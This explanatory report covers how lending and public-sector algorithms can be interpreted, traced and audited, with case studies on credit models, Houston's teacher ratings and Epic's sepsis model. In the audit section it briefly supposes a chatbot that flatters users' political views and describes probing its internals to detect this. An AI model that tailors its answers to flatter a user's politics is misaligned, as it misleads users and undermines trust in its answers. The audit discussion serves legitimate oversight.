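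### Predicting from the whole table

The models at the top of the leaderboard are tabular foundation models. Their developers train a neural network once, usually on artificial tables. To make each table, a program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, generates data from it, and picks some variables as features and one as the outcome. The program then hides some of the outcomes, and the network learns to predict them from the rest of the table. After training on many such tables, the network can make predictions for new ones.

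The lender gives this network its whole table of old loans, including who defaulted, along with a new applicant's details. The network then calculates the applicant's probability of default without changing its weights, so it isn't trained on the lender's loans.

Neuralk-AI describes the steps for Seldon, which has 213 million parameters:

1. The network turns each cell of the table into a list of numbers.
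2. Some layers combine information within a column, such as all the borrowers' incomes. Others combine information within a row, such as one borrower's income and debts. The two kinds alternate.
3. The network compresses each row into a single list of numbers.
4. It combines the new applicant's list with those of the old borrowers to produce a prediction.

Seldon does this eight times with altered versions of the table, for example with the columns in a different order, and averages the results.

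Predictions from a tabular foundation model trained on artificial tables are harder to trace than those from boosted trees. With 500 trees, a statistician can at least find every test that involves missed payments. The foundation model contains no rule about missed payments, because its developers fixed its weights before it processed any loans. The effect of a missed payment arises only when the network processes a particular table of loans together with a particular applicant's data.

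Every old loan in the table can also affect every new score. If a clerk corrects one borrower's record or the lender adds last month's loans, the same applicant may get a different estimate from the same version of the model. To reproduce a refusal, the lender must keep the exact table it used, the model version and the settings for the repeated calculations. Cheng and colleagues warn that mislabelled or unrepresentative rows can make predictions worse without an obvious sign.

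These models may still be partly readable. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Biloš and colleagues, who found that models with different designs make their final predictions in a simple way, based on similarity between rows. If so, a lender might be able to list the past borrowers who most influenced a refusal. It would still have to explain why the network treated those borrowers as similar to the applicant, and the network computes similarity from compressed rows that mix all the features.

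### What the extra accuracy is worth to a lender

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. It measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The foundation model TabPFN-3 did best, with an average AUC of 0.764. CatBoost, a boosted-tree program and the best of the older methods, reached 0.750. Out of 1,000 pairs, each with one defaulter and one repayer, TabPFN-3 would rank 14 more pairs correctly than CatBoost. The lead was small but fairly consistent, with foundation models scoring best in 57 of 70 test rounds.

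In a separate experiment, Baesens and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from nine of the datasets. With 750 loans, as a small lender might have, CatBoost, which uses boosted trees, barely beat the readable logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.677 against 0.673. TabPFN-3 reached 0.700. With 30,000 loans, its lead over CatBoost was smaller, at 0.763 against 0.754.

A rough calculation shows how much such gains could reduce defaults. Suppose that 22% of applicants would default, the average rate in the 14 datasets, and that the lender accepts the safest-scoring 700 of every 1,000. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of equal width. Raising the AUC from 0.673 to 0.700 would then reduce the number of defaults among the 700 borrowers from about 114 to about 107.

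The hypothetical lender gains 5,000 euros each time it lends to someone who repays instead of someone who defaults, so seven fewer defaults are worth about 35,000 euros per 1,000 applicants. Under the same assumptions, going from CatBoost's 0.750 to TabPFN-3's 0.764 avoids about four defaults. A large bank would probably want these gains, but a lender with a few hundred applicants a year might spend more than it gains on checking and defending a model that nobody can read.

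A model that ranks borrowers well can still get their default probabilities wrong. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression showed almost no overall bias. If TabPFN-3's estimates were 1.4 points too low at the lender's cut-off of 20%, the lender would accept people whose real risk was 21.4% and lose an average of 70 euros on each such loan. Baesens and colleagues note that lenders can correct such errors by adjusting the estimates to match observed default rates (recalibration).

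Readable models are much less accurate than black-box models at predicting what share of a defaulted loan the lender will lose. In samples of 130 loans from four datasets, TabPFN-3 accounted for about 45% of the variation in losses and linear regression for 17%. This fits the pattern on TabArena, where the accuracy gap is also wider when models predict numbers.

### When curves become too irregular to check

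Pair terms make additive models more accurate but can make them hard to check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and pair terms in such models are often so irregular that people can't compare them with what they know about the subject. For example, an EBM trained on Titanic passenger data had irregular curves for age and fare. A reader can look up the value for a passenger aged 43, but may not be able to tell whether a dip at that age reflects a real pattern or chance.

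Koike's alternative, the Bivariate Additive Model or BAM, restricts each pair term to a single smooth hill or valley. The training program chooses the pairs. A version for the Titanic has only three terms. For one passenger, the log-odds of survival are

−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92

which gives a 13% chance of survival. Almost all of this comes from the second term, which lowers the odds for adults in the lower class. A historian could check that against the records.

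Koike tested BAM with 15 terms on six datasets. The first three columns below show prediction errors, so lower is better, and the last three show AUCs, so higher is better. The last row gives the better result from two black boxes, the boosted-tree program XGBoost and a neural network.

| Model | House prices | Bike rentals | Wine quality | Titanic | Adult | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
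| Linear or logistic | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.857 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| BAM | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.831 |
| Better black box | 0.469 | 40.6 | 0.633 | 0.852 | 0.928 | 0.824 |

For the three yes-or-no tasks on the right, the choice of model makes little difference. On the diabetes data, logistic regression does as well as the black boxes, as Rudin would have expected. EBMs with pair terms match or beat both black boxes on four of the six datasets, but fall behind on bike rentals and wine quality.

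On bike rentals, an EBM's error halves when it can use pairs of features, and BAM, with its smooth pair terms, also does much better than an EBM without pairs. But the restriction to simple shapes raises BAM's error, which is about 34% higher than that of the EBM with pairs on bike rentals and about 27% higher on house prices. Some of the accuracy of additive models therefore comes from the irregular shapes that Koike considers too hard to check.

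The comparison is limited because Koike used mostly default settings and left out tabular foundation models. The evidence that BAM is easier to check consists of example plots, with no test on human readers.

### Many models for the same data

BAM's results depend on the random numbers at the start of its training, so Koike trained it ten times for each test and kept the version that fitted best. Another version might have fitted almost as well using different pairs of features. Researchers use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where very different models fit the same data about equally well.

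Rudin uses this effect to explain why accurate readable models might be common. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best, and Rudin suggests using boosted trees as the benchmark for the best accuracy. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin offers this as a theory. Even if a simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation.

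The size of the set depends on the margin allowed and the model used as the standard. On TabArena, a lender that tolerates 5% more error than boosted trees could often include an EBM. If the lender uses Kumo-Tabular as the standard instead, it may find no readable model within that margin.

The same effect is a problem for applicants, because equally accurate models can give the same person different risks. Suppose the lender's scorecard, its model with the debt-ratio condition and its small neural network all fit past loans equally well. They all give the original applicant a risk of 29%. Another applicant has the same income and one missed payment, but a debt ratio of 40 instead of 45. The scorecard gives this person a risk of 25%, the second model 12% and the network just under 20%. The lender would refuse the loan if it used the scorecard and approve it if it used either of the other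 models, so the result depends on which model the lender chose.

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people. If each is wrong about 20% of people, they can disagree about as many as 40%, provided they make their mistakes on different people. Models that score applicants very similarly can also disagree often. Suppose that the scores of two models follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, and that each model refuses the 30% of applicants it scores as riskiest. The models will then reach opposite decisions on about 12% of applicants, and the second will accept about one in five of the people the first refuses. These figures depend on the assumptions, so real rates will vary. A lender can measure its own rate by training several equally accurate models and comparing their decisions.

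Rudin sees the variety of good models as an advantage, because an expert can choose the one that is easiest to read. That helps the lender and anyone who has to check the model. But the choice is no less arbitrary for an applicant whom another good model would have accepted, since readable scorecards can disagree just as neural networks can. The lender could average several models, which makes the result harder to read, or ask a loan officer to review the applicants on whom good models disagree.

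Rudin also proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This would show whether the black box is more accurate. If they also reported how many people would get a different decision from the readable model, applicants could see how often the choice of model affects the outcome.

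## At which processing stages is the path from data to decision lost?

A lender that keeps its readable three-feature scorecard may still be unable to explain a refusal, because the scorecard is only one step between an applicant's papers and the decision. If the applicant complains, an investigator trying to trace the refusal letter back to the original documents has to work through eight processing stages, and information can be lost at each of them.

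| Stage | What goes in and what comes out | What can disappear | Record that would preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual override | The software's proposal becomes the final decision | The loan officer's reason | Who changed what, when and why |
| Cut-off | A risk of 29% becomes "refuse" | How far the risk was above the limit | The risk and the limit on that day |
| Scoring | Three features become a risk | The feature values | The exact values used |
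| Choice of model version | A request for a score goes to one set of coefficients | Which set it was | A version number stored with each score |
| Training run | A table of old loans becomes coefficients | Which loans and settings produced them | Copies of the table, code and settings |
| Constructing features | Debts, dates and incomes become ratios and counts | Which debts and dates counted | The definition and code of each feature |
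| Cleaning and filling in | A table with errors and gaps becomes a complete one | Which values are real, and which rows are gone | The original table and a list of changes, with reasons |
| Source records | Forms and suppliers' files become a table | Earlier versions and deleted entries | Dated copies and a history of changes |

The lender runs the last three stages twice, first to prepare the old loans for training and later to prepare each new application. The investigator needs records of both, since the two programs may treat a blank field differently.

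### From the letter back to the training run

If a loan officer can overrule the software without recording a reason, an investigator can't tell whether the score affected the decision. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) found this problem at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts choose search terms, TalentClue's software returns matching candidates, and the analysts pick a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies, but the agency had no record of the search terms, the candidates left out of the results, or the analysts' reasons for their choices. TalentClue also withheld its matching and ranking method from the agency.

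The cut-off hides the score, because a refusal looks the same whether the risk was 21% or 80%. A fixed cut-off is at least easy to record. According to journalists at Lighthouse Reports, the city of Rotterdam instead ranked welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud and referred the top 10% for investigation. Whether someone was in the top 10% depended on everyone else's score, so the city would need that year's full list to reconstruct one referral.

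To recalculate the score, the investigator needs the coefficients from the day of the decision. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and Lighthouse Reports found that only 70% of the variables were the same in the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions. An investigator who tests the later model may therefore learn little about a referral made in 2018.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two free tools that teams often combine to track versions and training runs. MLflow logs the settings and results of each run and keeps a register of model versions. DVC identifies each data file by its contents, so a saved version of the code points to the exact bytes used in training. The W3C PROV standard gives such tools a common vocabulary for things (a loan table), activities (a training run) and the people or programs responsible. The investigator could then establish which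 run produced the coefficients, and from which table, but not necessarily how the numbers in that table were produced.

### Features that depend on a definition

Suppose the applicant's debt ratio of 45 comes from a data supplier that counts a car loan of 4,500 euros as a debt. Without the car loan, the applicant's debts would be 9,000 euros instead of 13,500, the ratio would be 30, and the risk would fall from 29% to 18%, so the lender would approve the application. If the supplier never recorded which debts it counts, the lender can't tell from the ratio whether the car loan is included.

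Features that depend on dates can be wrong even when nobody has changed the model. The US regulator for consumer finance, CFPB (2025), describes such an error at the credit agency Equifax. Equifax had put "test code" on a live scoring server, and from 17 March to 8 April 2022 its software calculated some features as of a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring models, including FICO's, then used the wrong values. More than 600,000 people got scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB ordered Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty for this error and for failures in handling consumers' disputes.

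The same mistake could explain the applicant's refusal. Suppose the lender counts only payments missed in the past 24 months, and the applicant missed one 30 months ago. The correct count is zero, which gives a risk of 14%. If the program counts back from a date one year ago, the missed payment appears to be 18 months old, so the program includes it and calculates a risk of 29%.

### A blank income

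Suppose the applicant earns 30,000 euros but the income field is blank. The scorecard requires a number, so a cleaning program fills one in. If the program uses 70, the log-odds are −3 + 1.8 + 0.9 − 1.4 = −1.7. This gives a risk of about 15%, which changes the refusal to an approval. The table below compares several rules for filling in the blank, using invented averages and keeping the supplier's debt ratio at 45.

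| Rule for a blank income | Value used | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the applicant | 30 | 29% | refuse |
| Enter zero | 0 | 43% | refuse |
| Enter the median of past borrowers | 42 | 24% | refuse |
| Enter the mean of past borrowers | 56 | 19% | approve |
| Enter the mean for the applicant's occupation | 70 | 15% | approve |

The mean is higher than the median because a few very high earners raise it. Here, the choice between them determines whether the applicant gets the loan, though few people would think of it as a lending decision.

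The order of the steps matters too. If the lender itself calculates the debt ratio after filling in an income of 70, the ratio drops to 19 and the risk to 6%. *ShapleyPipe* (2025) reports such effects on whole models. Replacing one preparation step with another changed performance by 24% on one dataset, and swapping the order of two steps changed it by 3.6% on another.

Once a program fills in a missing value, that value looks like any other. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Approach for Graduate Admission Prediction* (2026) describes a university admissions model whose developers assigned the median grade average, 3.8, to 2,283 applicants who had none recorded. In the finished grade column, those applicants look the same as applicants who really had a 3.8. An extra column marking the filled-in values would preserve the difference.

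A written rule also helps, because another team could repeat or dispute the choice it describes. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) explains that length of employment was left out because it was only weakly related to default. About 9.5% of borrowers had no figure for their number of mortgages, and the missing values were filled in with the average for borrowers with a similar number of credit accounts.

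Repeating a step doesn't show that it was sensible. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested eleven ways of filtering intensive-care records. They argue that code and tables of limits are not enough, and that researchers must also explain why each filter suits the medical question. Few doctors would object to one of the filters, which removed impossible heart rates as high as 9,999,999 beats per minute. It deleted only 507 of about 1.16 million readings but lowered the average from 98.6 to 90.

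Another filter deleted every patient with at least 10% of readings missing. Gaps often occur when patients are very ill, in surgery or moving between wards, so this filter changes which patients the model learns from. Subedar and colleagues found that such filters strongly affected predictions of death in hospital, though their paper is inconsistent about whether the task became easier or harder.

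### When the choice doesn't matter

Many predictions are the same whichever rule fills in missing values. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) found this for most cases when the model is a single decision tree, because the known features determine the prediction. This is sometimes true of the lender's scorecard too. It would refuse an applicant with a debt ratio of 45 and three missed payments at any income below about 144,000 euros, so the investigator could ignore a blank income field.

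For other applicants, the investigator can try every plausible choice. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) uses multiverse analysis, which prepares the data in every combination of reasonable ways and compares the results. For the refused applicant, there might be four ways to fill in the income, two definitions of debt and two ways to count missed payments, which makes 16 combinations. The resulting risks range from 4% to 43%, and only four combinations lead to a refusal.

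The effect of these choices varies by task. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2025) measured the share of people about whom equally good models can disagree. When the models predicted income, the method used to fill in missing data changed this share from 14% to 24%. The researchers had designed methods to raise or lower the share, so ordinary methods may differ less.

Trying all the combinations shows how much a decision depends on data preparation, but it can't show which combination the lender used. To find that out, someone must record the changes as they happen. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) introduces a system that links each row of a new table to the rows it came from. The system stores which rows remain when a program drops some, and which pairs of rows were combined when a program joins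 two tables. Filling in a value leaves the rows in place, so the system records which column changed. It keeps the links in working memory to help developers catch mistakes early, so a lender would have to save them to answer a complaint a year later.

### What the source records leave out

Some information is lost before data cleaning begins. Rotterdam's training data used one fraud label for both deliberate violations and honest mistakes, so no later step can separate the two. The data also had codes for 265 languages, and many people had the code "0", which the city admitted it didn't understand. Those people were overrepresented among the high-risk cases.

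How each case got into the training data also matters. Rotterdam trained its model on people it had already investigated, some chosen at random and others because of tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. Lighthouse Reports couldn't find out which people the city had chosen at random.

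A lender's records have a similar gap, because the lender never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) explains that the loans available for training therefore differ from the applications a lender receives. Logging cannot recover the missing outcomes, but the lender can record the rule it used to accept borrowers at the time, so that a later modeller knows which applicants are missing from the data.

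Deleting data can also erase part of the path from data to decision. When Equifax removed a disputed item from someone's file, it usually kept a hidden trace to stop the item from coming back. According to the CFPB, however, it sometimes deleted the item completely. An investigator would have no sign that it had been there, and nothing would prevent the same mistake from returning.

### One wrong score, several possible causes

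Suppose the investigator finds another applicant whose papers also show a debt ratio of 45, one missed payment and an income of 30,000 euros. This person got a loan because the lender's file gives a risk of 15% instead of 29%. Any of these mistakes would produce exactly that result:

- A cleaning program used an income of 70 instead of 30.
- A supplier reported a debt ratio of 25 instead of 45.
- The server used an old version of the scorecard with a constant of −3.8 instead of −3.

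Each of the three mistakes makes the log-odds −1.7. If the lender stored only the score, the investigator knows that something went wrong but not where. The lender then can't tell whether to recheck everyone with a blank income, everyone whose data came from that supplier, or everyone scored by that server, and it can't rule out any of the mistakes for its other customers.

Gaps at different stages also compound. If each of the eight stages left a usable record for 90% of applicants, independently of the others, the whole path could be traced for only 43% of them.

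Galdón-Clavell found that women reached Barcelona Activa's shortlists for jobs with mid-range salaries at about 79% of the rate for men. The search terms, TalentClue's ranking or the analysts' final choices could have caused this gap. Without records of these steps, the agency can't tell which one to change.

### The Houston teachers

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District began rating teachers partly by EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the statewide average. Dividing the result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, gives an index. Teachers with an index below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

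The teachers' union and several teachers sued. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), teachers could check which students counted towards their scores and how much of each student's teaching the district credited to them. They did not have SAS's equations, code or decision rules, or all the test results behind the calculation, including those of the students used for comparison.

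SAS kept its method secret from the district too, and the district never checked the scores it received. The district conceded that teachers who tried to recompute their own scores would fail. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code and could not recompute the scores either. A teacher could not have distinguished a typing mistake in the test data from a bug in the software.

The district also told teachers that it couldn't correct a single score in isolation. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's results. Correcting one score can affect the others because the scores are relative. Suppose three teachers' classes improve by 4, 6 and 8 points. The average is 6, so the teachers score −2, 0 and +2. If someone corrects the 8 to 11, the average rises to 7, and the first two teachers' scores fall to −3 and −1, although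 their own classes' results haven't changed.

With thousands of teachers, one correction would barely move a simple average, but even a tiny change can alter the rating of a teacher near a cut-off. A teacher with an index of −2.01 got a worse rating than one with −1.99. The court concluded that a teacher could not verify one score without the data behind all the scores.

On 4 May 2017, the court ruled on the district's request to decide the case in its favour without a trial. It refused the request on one claim, procedural due process, the right to a fair chance to contest a decision such as a dismissal. The judge relied on a 1982 case about air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. Houston's teachers had no way to check their scores either. The court did not require SAS to reveal its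 secrets and said the proper remedy would be to overturn the district's policy.

The teachers lost their other claims, including that EVAAS was an irrational way to judge them. The court held that governments may use blunt tools, and one of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The court did not find that any particular score was wrong, but the remaining claim survived because the teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct.

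The district settled in October 2017 and agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). It also agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, a national teachers' union.

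### Recording, repeating and understanding

Better record-keeping would help with only some of these failures. The search terms that Barcelona's analysts didn't write down are lost, but the agency could start saving new ones immediately.

Other steps leave a full record but still can't be repeated exactly. When a computer trains a network on many processors, it may add up the same numbers in a different order each time. This changes the rounding slightly, and training can magnify the difference until the weights are no longer the same. *A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes between whether a run repeats exactly under fixed conditions and how much the results vary between runs. For a loan applicant, exact repetition may not matter much, because a lender that has saved the finished weights can still recalculate the score. The lender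 can also train the network 20 times and count how often the applicant is refused, to see how much the decision depends on chance.

Rotterdam's model could be run again but was still hard to understand. Lighthouse Reports had the code, the finished model and, because of a mistake by the city, the training data, so its journalists could calculate a score for any combination of the 315 inputs. But the model added up the results of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and more logs would not have made the trees easier to read. To learn how gender affected the scores, the journalists scored two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman.

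### A log for every training example

Most tracking tools record that a table went into a training run. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, built FG-Trac to follow each example in the table. It keeps five logs:

1. A code for each person, calculated from their identifier.
2. The example's role, such as training or testing.
3. For models that combine several kinds of data, such as brain scans and personal details, how much attention the model gave to each kind.
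4. Scores that estimate how much each training example helped or hindered particular predictions.
5. A general log of times, model versions, computing costs and training events.

The fourth log uses the slopes that guide training. At any point in training, each example has its own slope for every weight. FG-Trac multiplies the slopes of two examples, weight by weight, and adds the results. If one borrower's slopes are 2 and −1 and another's are 3 and 1, the sum is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. Because the sum is positive, a small training step that reduces the error on one borrower should also reduce it on the other. If the sum were negative, the same step should increase the error on the other. FG-Trac repeats this calculation at several saved points in training and adds the sums.

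To reveal tampering, FG-Trac runs every log entry through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. Changing one character of the entry gives a completely different code. FG-Trac then combines the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single code remains, called the Merkle root. It publishes the root on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly rewrite. If the operator later alters an entry, the recalculated root no longer matches the published one. To check one entry among a million against the published root, an auditor needs only that entry and about 20 other codes.

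Chen and colleagues measured training time on one set of everyday images and two sets of brain scans. The times below are for one pass through the training data.

| Dataset | Examples | Time without logging | Time with logging | Size of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
| ABIDE (brain scans) | 871 | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 1.1 GB |
| ADHD-200 (brain scans) | 582 | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 0.48 GB |

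Logging slowed training by less than 2% on the images but made it take 2.5 to 2.9 times as long on the brain scans, where each pass was very short without logging. Accuracy barely changed. The logs took up about 20 kilobytes per image but more than a megabyte per person in ABIDE, so storage could become expensive for an organisation with millions of customers.

Even a complete FG-Trac log would not explain the refused applicant's result. The applicant was not one of the training examples, and the system logged nothing while making predictions in these experiments. The lender would have to save the applicant's feature values, the cut-off and any override separately. FG-Trac's entries contain identifiers and summary statistics instead of the data, so they probably wouldn't show that a program had replaced a blank income with 70. The method needs slopes for the model's weights, which a network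 or the scorecard can provide but an ordinary set of boosted trees can't.

A matching root proves that nobody has changed an entry since the system published the root, but not that the entry was true. A tamper-evident log would also preserve a clerk's typing mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FG-Trac doesn't protect against an operator who switches off the logging before the system commits the entries.

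The contribution scores are also estimates, based in the experiments on three points in training and only the last layer of the network. One participant in ADHD-200 had a positive influence on 22 other people and a negative influence on 36, with a net score of about 7,487. That score has no natural unit, and it doesn't show what in the participant's data mattered or whether anyone would have received a different prediction without that data.

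Estimates of this kind can also depend on how the data was cleaned beforehand. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) tested other methods of valuing training examples and found that the ranking of examples changed with how researchers handled missing values. A lender might therefore log every contribution correctly and still get a different list of influential borrowers if it filled in missing incomes another way.

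## What can an auditor establish without that path?

An auditor can test how the system behaves even if the lender's records have too many gaps to trace a refusal, or its model is too complicated to read. What the tests can establish depends on what the lender lets the auditor see.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into four kinds. With queries only, often called black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs. With partial internals, the auditor also sees some intermediate values, such as the probability behind a yes-or-no answer. With full internals, the auditor sees every weight and intermediate value and may also retrain the model. The fourth kind is access to documents and data about the model's development, including the training data, the code and the results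 of the company's own tests.

An auditor can have all of a model's weights but no documents, or all the documents but no weights. The table illustrates each kind of access with a lender whose software outputs only "approve" or "refuse".

| Access | Questions the auditor can answer | Questions that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Does the answer change if only the postcode changes? How many of these test applicants does the system refuse? | Why does the answer change? Would some untested application get an absurd answer? |
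| Partial internals, such as the estimated risk | How close to the cut-off was a refused applicant? | How does the model calculate the risk? |
| Full internals | Which small changes to an application move the risk most? | Which borrowers did the lender train on? Did it know about a fault? |
| Documents and data about development | Who is missing from the training data? What did the lender do about faults it found? | How does the finished model treat a particular applicant? |

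To check whether the predictions were right, the auditor also needs to know what later happened to the people concerned, which neither querying the model nor inspecting its weights can reveal.

### Are queries enough?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query the finished model. Models that share the same training data, training method or network design can still behave differently, so only tests on the finished model provide evidence about the system that will make the decisions.

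Queries also have practical advantages. The lender can keep its formula and its customers' data private. The auditor can test the system before launch, using hypothetical applicants, and can repeat the same test after the lender replaces its scorecard with a neural network. Software can judge thousands of test applications quickly, while a lender's loan officers might need weeks.

Still, documents can reveal a problem earlier. Around 2017, a formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which spread emotional posts more widely. According to Cen and Alur, the company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula at the start could have asked Facebook to justify the weighting.

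Casper and colleagues object that there are far too many possible inputs to test. Suppose an auditor sends the lender's system 3,000 random applications and gets no absurd answers. If the system failed on 0.1% of applications, there would be a 5% chance of this result, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A lender with 100,000 applicants a year could be giving about 100 of them absurd answers. An auditor who has a neural network's weights can calculate which changes to an application push the output towards a failure, instead of guessing.

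Access to a model's full internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor can find cases of flattery by querying the chatbot, but finding none is weak evidence that it doesn't flatter. With full internals, the auditor can train a second program to predict, from the chatbot's intermediate values, whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If that program fails, the chatbot is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This isn't proof, because a better program might succeed.

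The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always enough, because queries don't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, but they think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process. Their main example is hiring software, where the auditor wants to know how often it selects people from different groups. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with large general-purpose models, where a single rare failure may matter more than any average.

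### A gap of five percentage points

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the lender approves men and women at different rates. The auditor starts by assuming that the rates are equal and gives up this assumption only if the data would be very unlikely under it. At the usual 5% level, 5% of such audits will report a gap when there is none. The auditor also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap if the true rates are 60% for men and 55% for women. The number of cases needed in each group is

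(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no decisions vary by chance. The formula squares the gap of 0.05, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many cases.

Suppose the auditor checks 1,530 men and 1,530 women and finds that the lender approved 918 men (60%) and 842 women (55%). If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear in about one audit in 200. The margin of error is 3.5 percentage points, so the true gap probably lies between 1.5 and 8.5 points.

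This is good evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show the cause. The lender might approve 80% of applicants with a debt ratio below 40 and 30% of everyone else, whatever their sex. If 60% of the men and 50% of the women have ratios below 40, the lender will approve 60% of the men and 55% of the women. A stricter cut-off for women could produce the same figures.

The auditor can help distinguish these explanations by querying the model with pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex. If the form has no field for sex, the auditor can vary features linked to sex, such as part-time work.

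The result also doesn't show whether the lender wronged any particular woman. It refused 688 of the women and would have refused 612 at the men's rate, but the figures don't identify 76 women who should have had a loan. A lender with equal approval rates may still have wronged someone, for instance if a clerk typed an income of 3 instead of 30. Cen and Alur acknowledge that such a test may not reveal a mistake in a specific case or help the person harmed get redress.

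They compare the auditor's starting assumption to a legal presumption, because it determines who has the burden of proof. With only 200 men and 200 women, the test would detect the five-point gap about 17% of the time. If auditors presume that the lender complies, the lender therefore benefits from handing over as little data as possible.

The incentive reverses if the lender has to prove that its gap is below a limit of, say, five points. With 200 cases per group, the lender would fail even if the measured approval rates were identical, because the true gap could still be as large as eight points. With 1,530 cases per group, it would pass if the measured gap was two points or less.

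New York City's rules for hiring software require enough data for a "statistically significant" bias audit, but they don't specify which assumption the audit should test. Cen and Alur point out that a test can reject this assumption but never confirm it. If auditors start by assuming that a tool is fair, and it is, more data won't normally produce a significant result.

Auditors who run many tests need a stricter standard for each one. When there are no real differences, an auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

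### The Epic sepsis model: outcomes without the formula

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that warns staff which patients may develop it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, though Epic did not disclose the formula.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 hospital stays. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The study found an AUC of 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. This was substantially worse than the figure Epic had given.

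The researchers discovered this without the formula. But an audit based on outcomes depends on how the auditor defines the outcome. One of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

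The result at one hospital may not hold at another either. Outside tests of the model have produced AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

The AUC also couldn't show why the model did badly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several possible reasons, including the model's use of antibiotics as a feature. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a warning based on the prescription may come too late to help. The first version was a form of logistic regression, so an expert with the formula could have spotted this feature directly.

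In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses boosted trees and lets hospitals adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For the last row of the table, they set each cut-off so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
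| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

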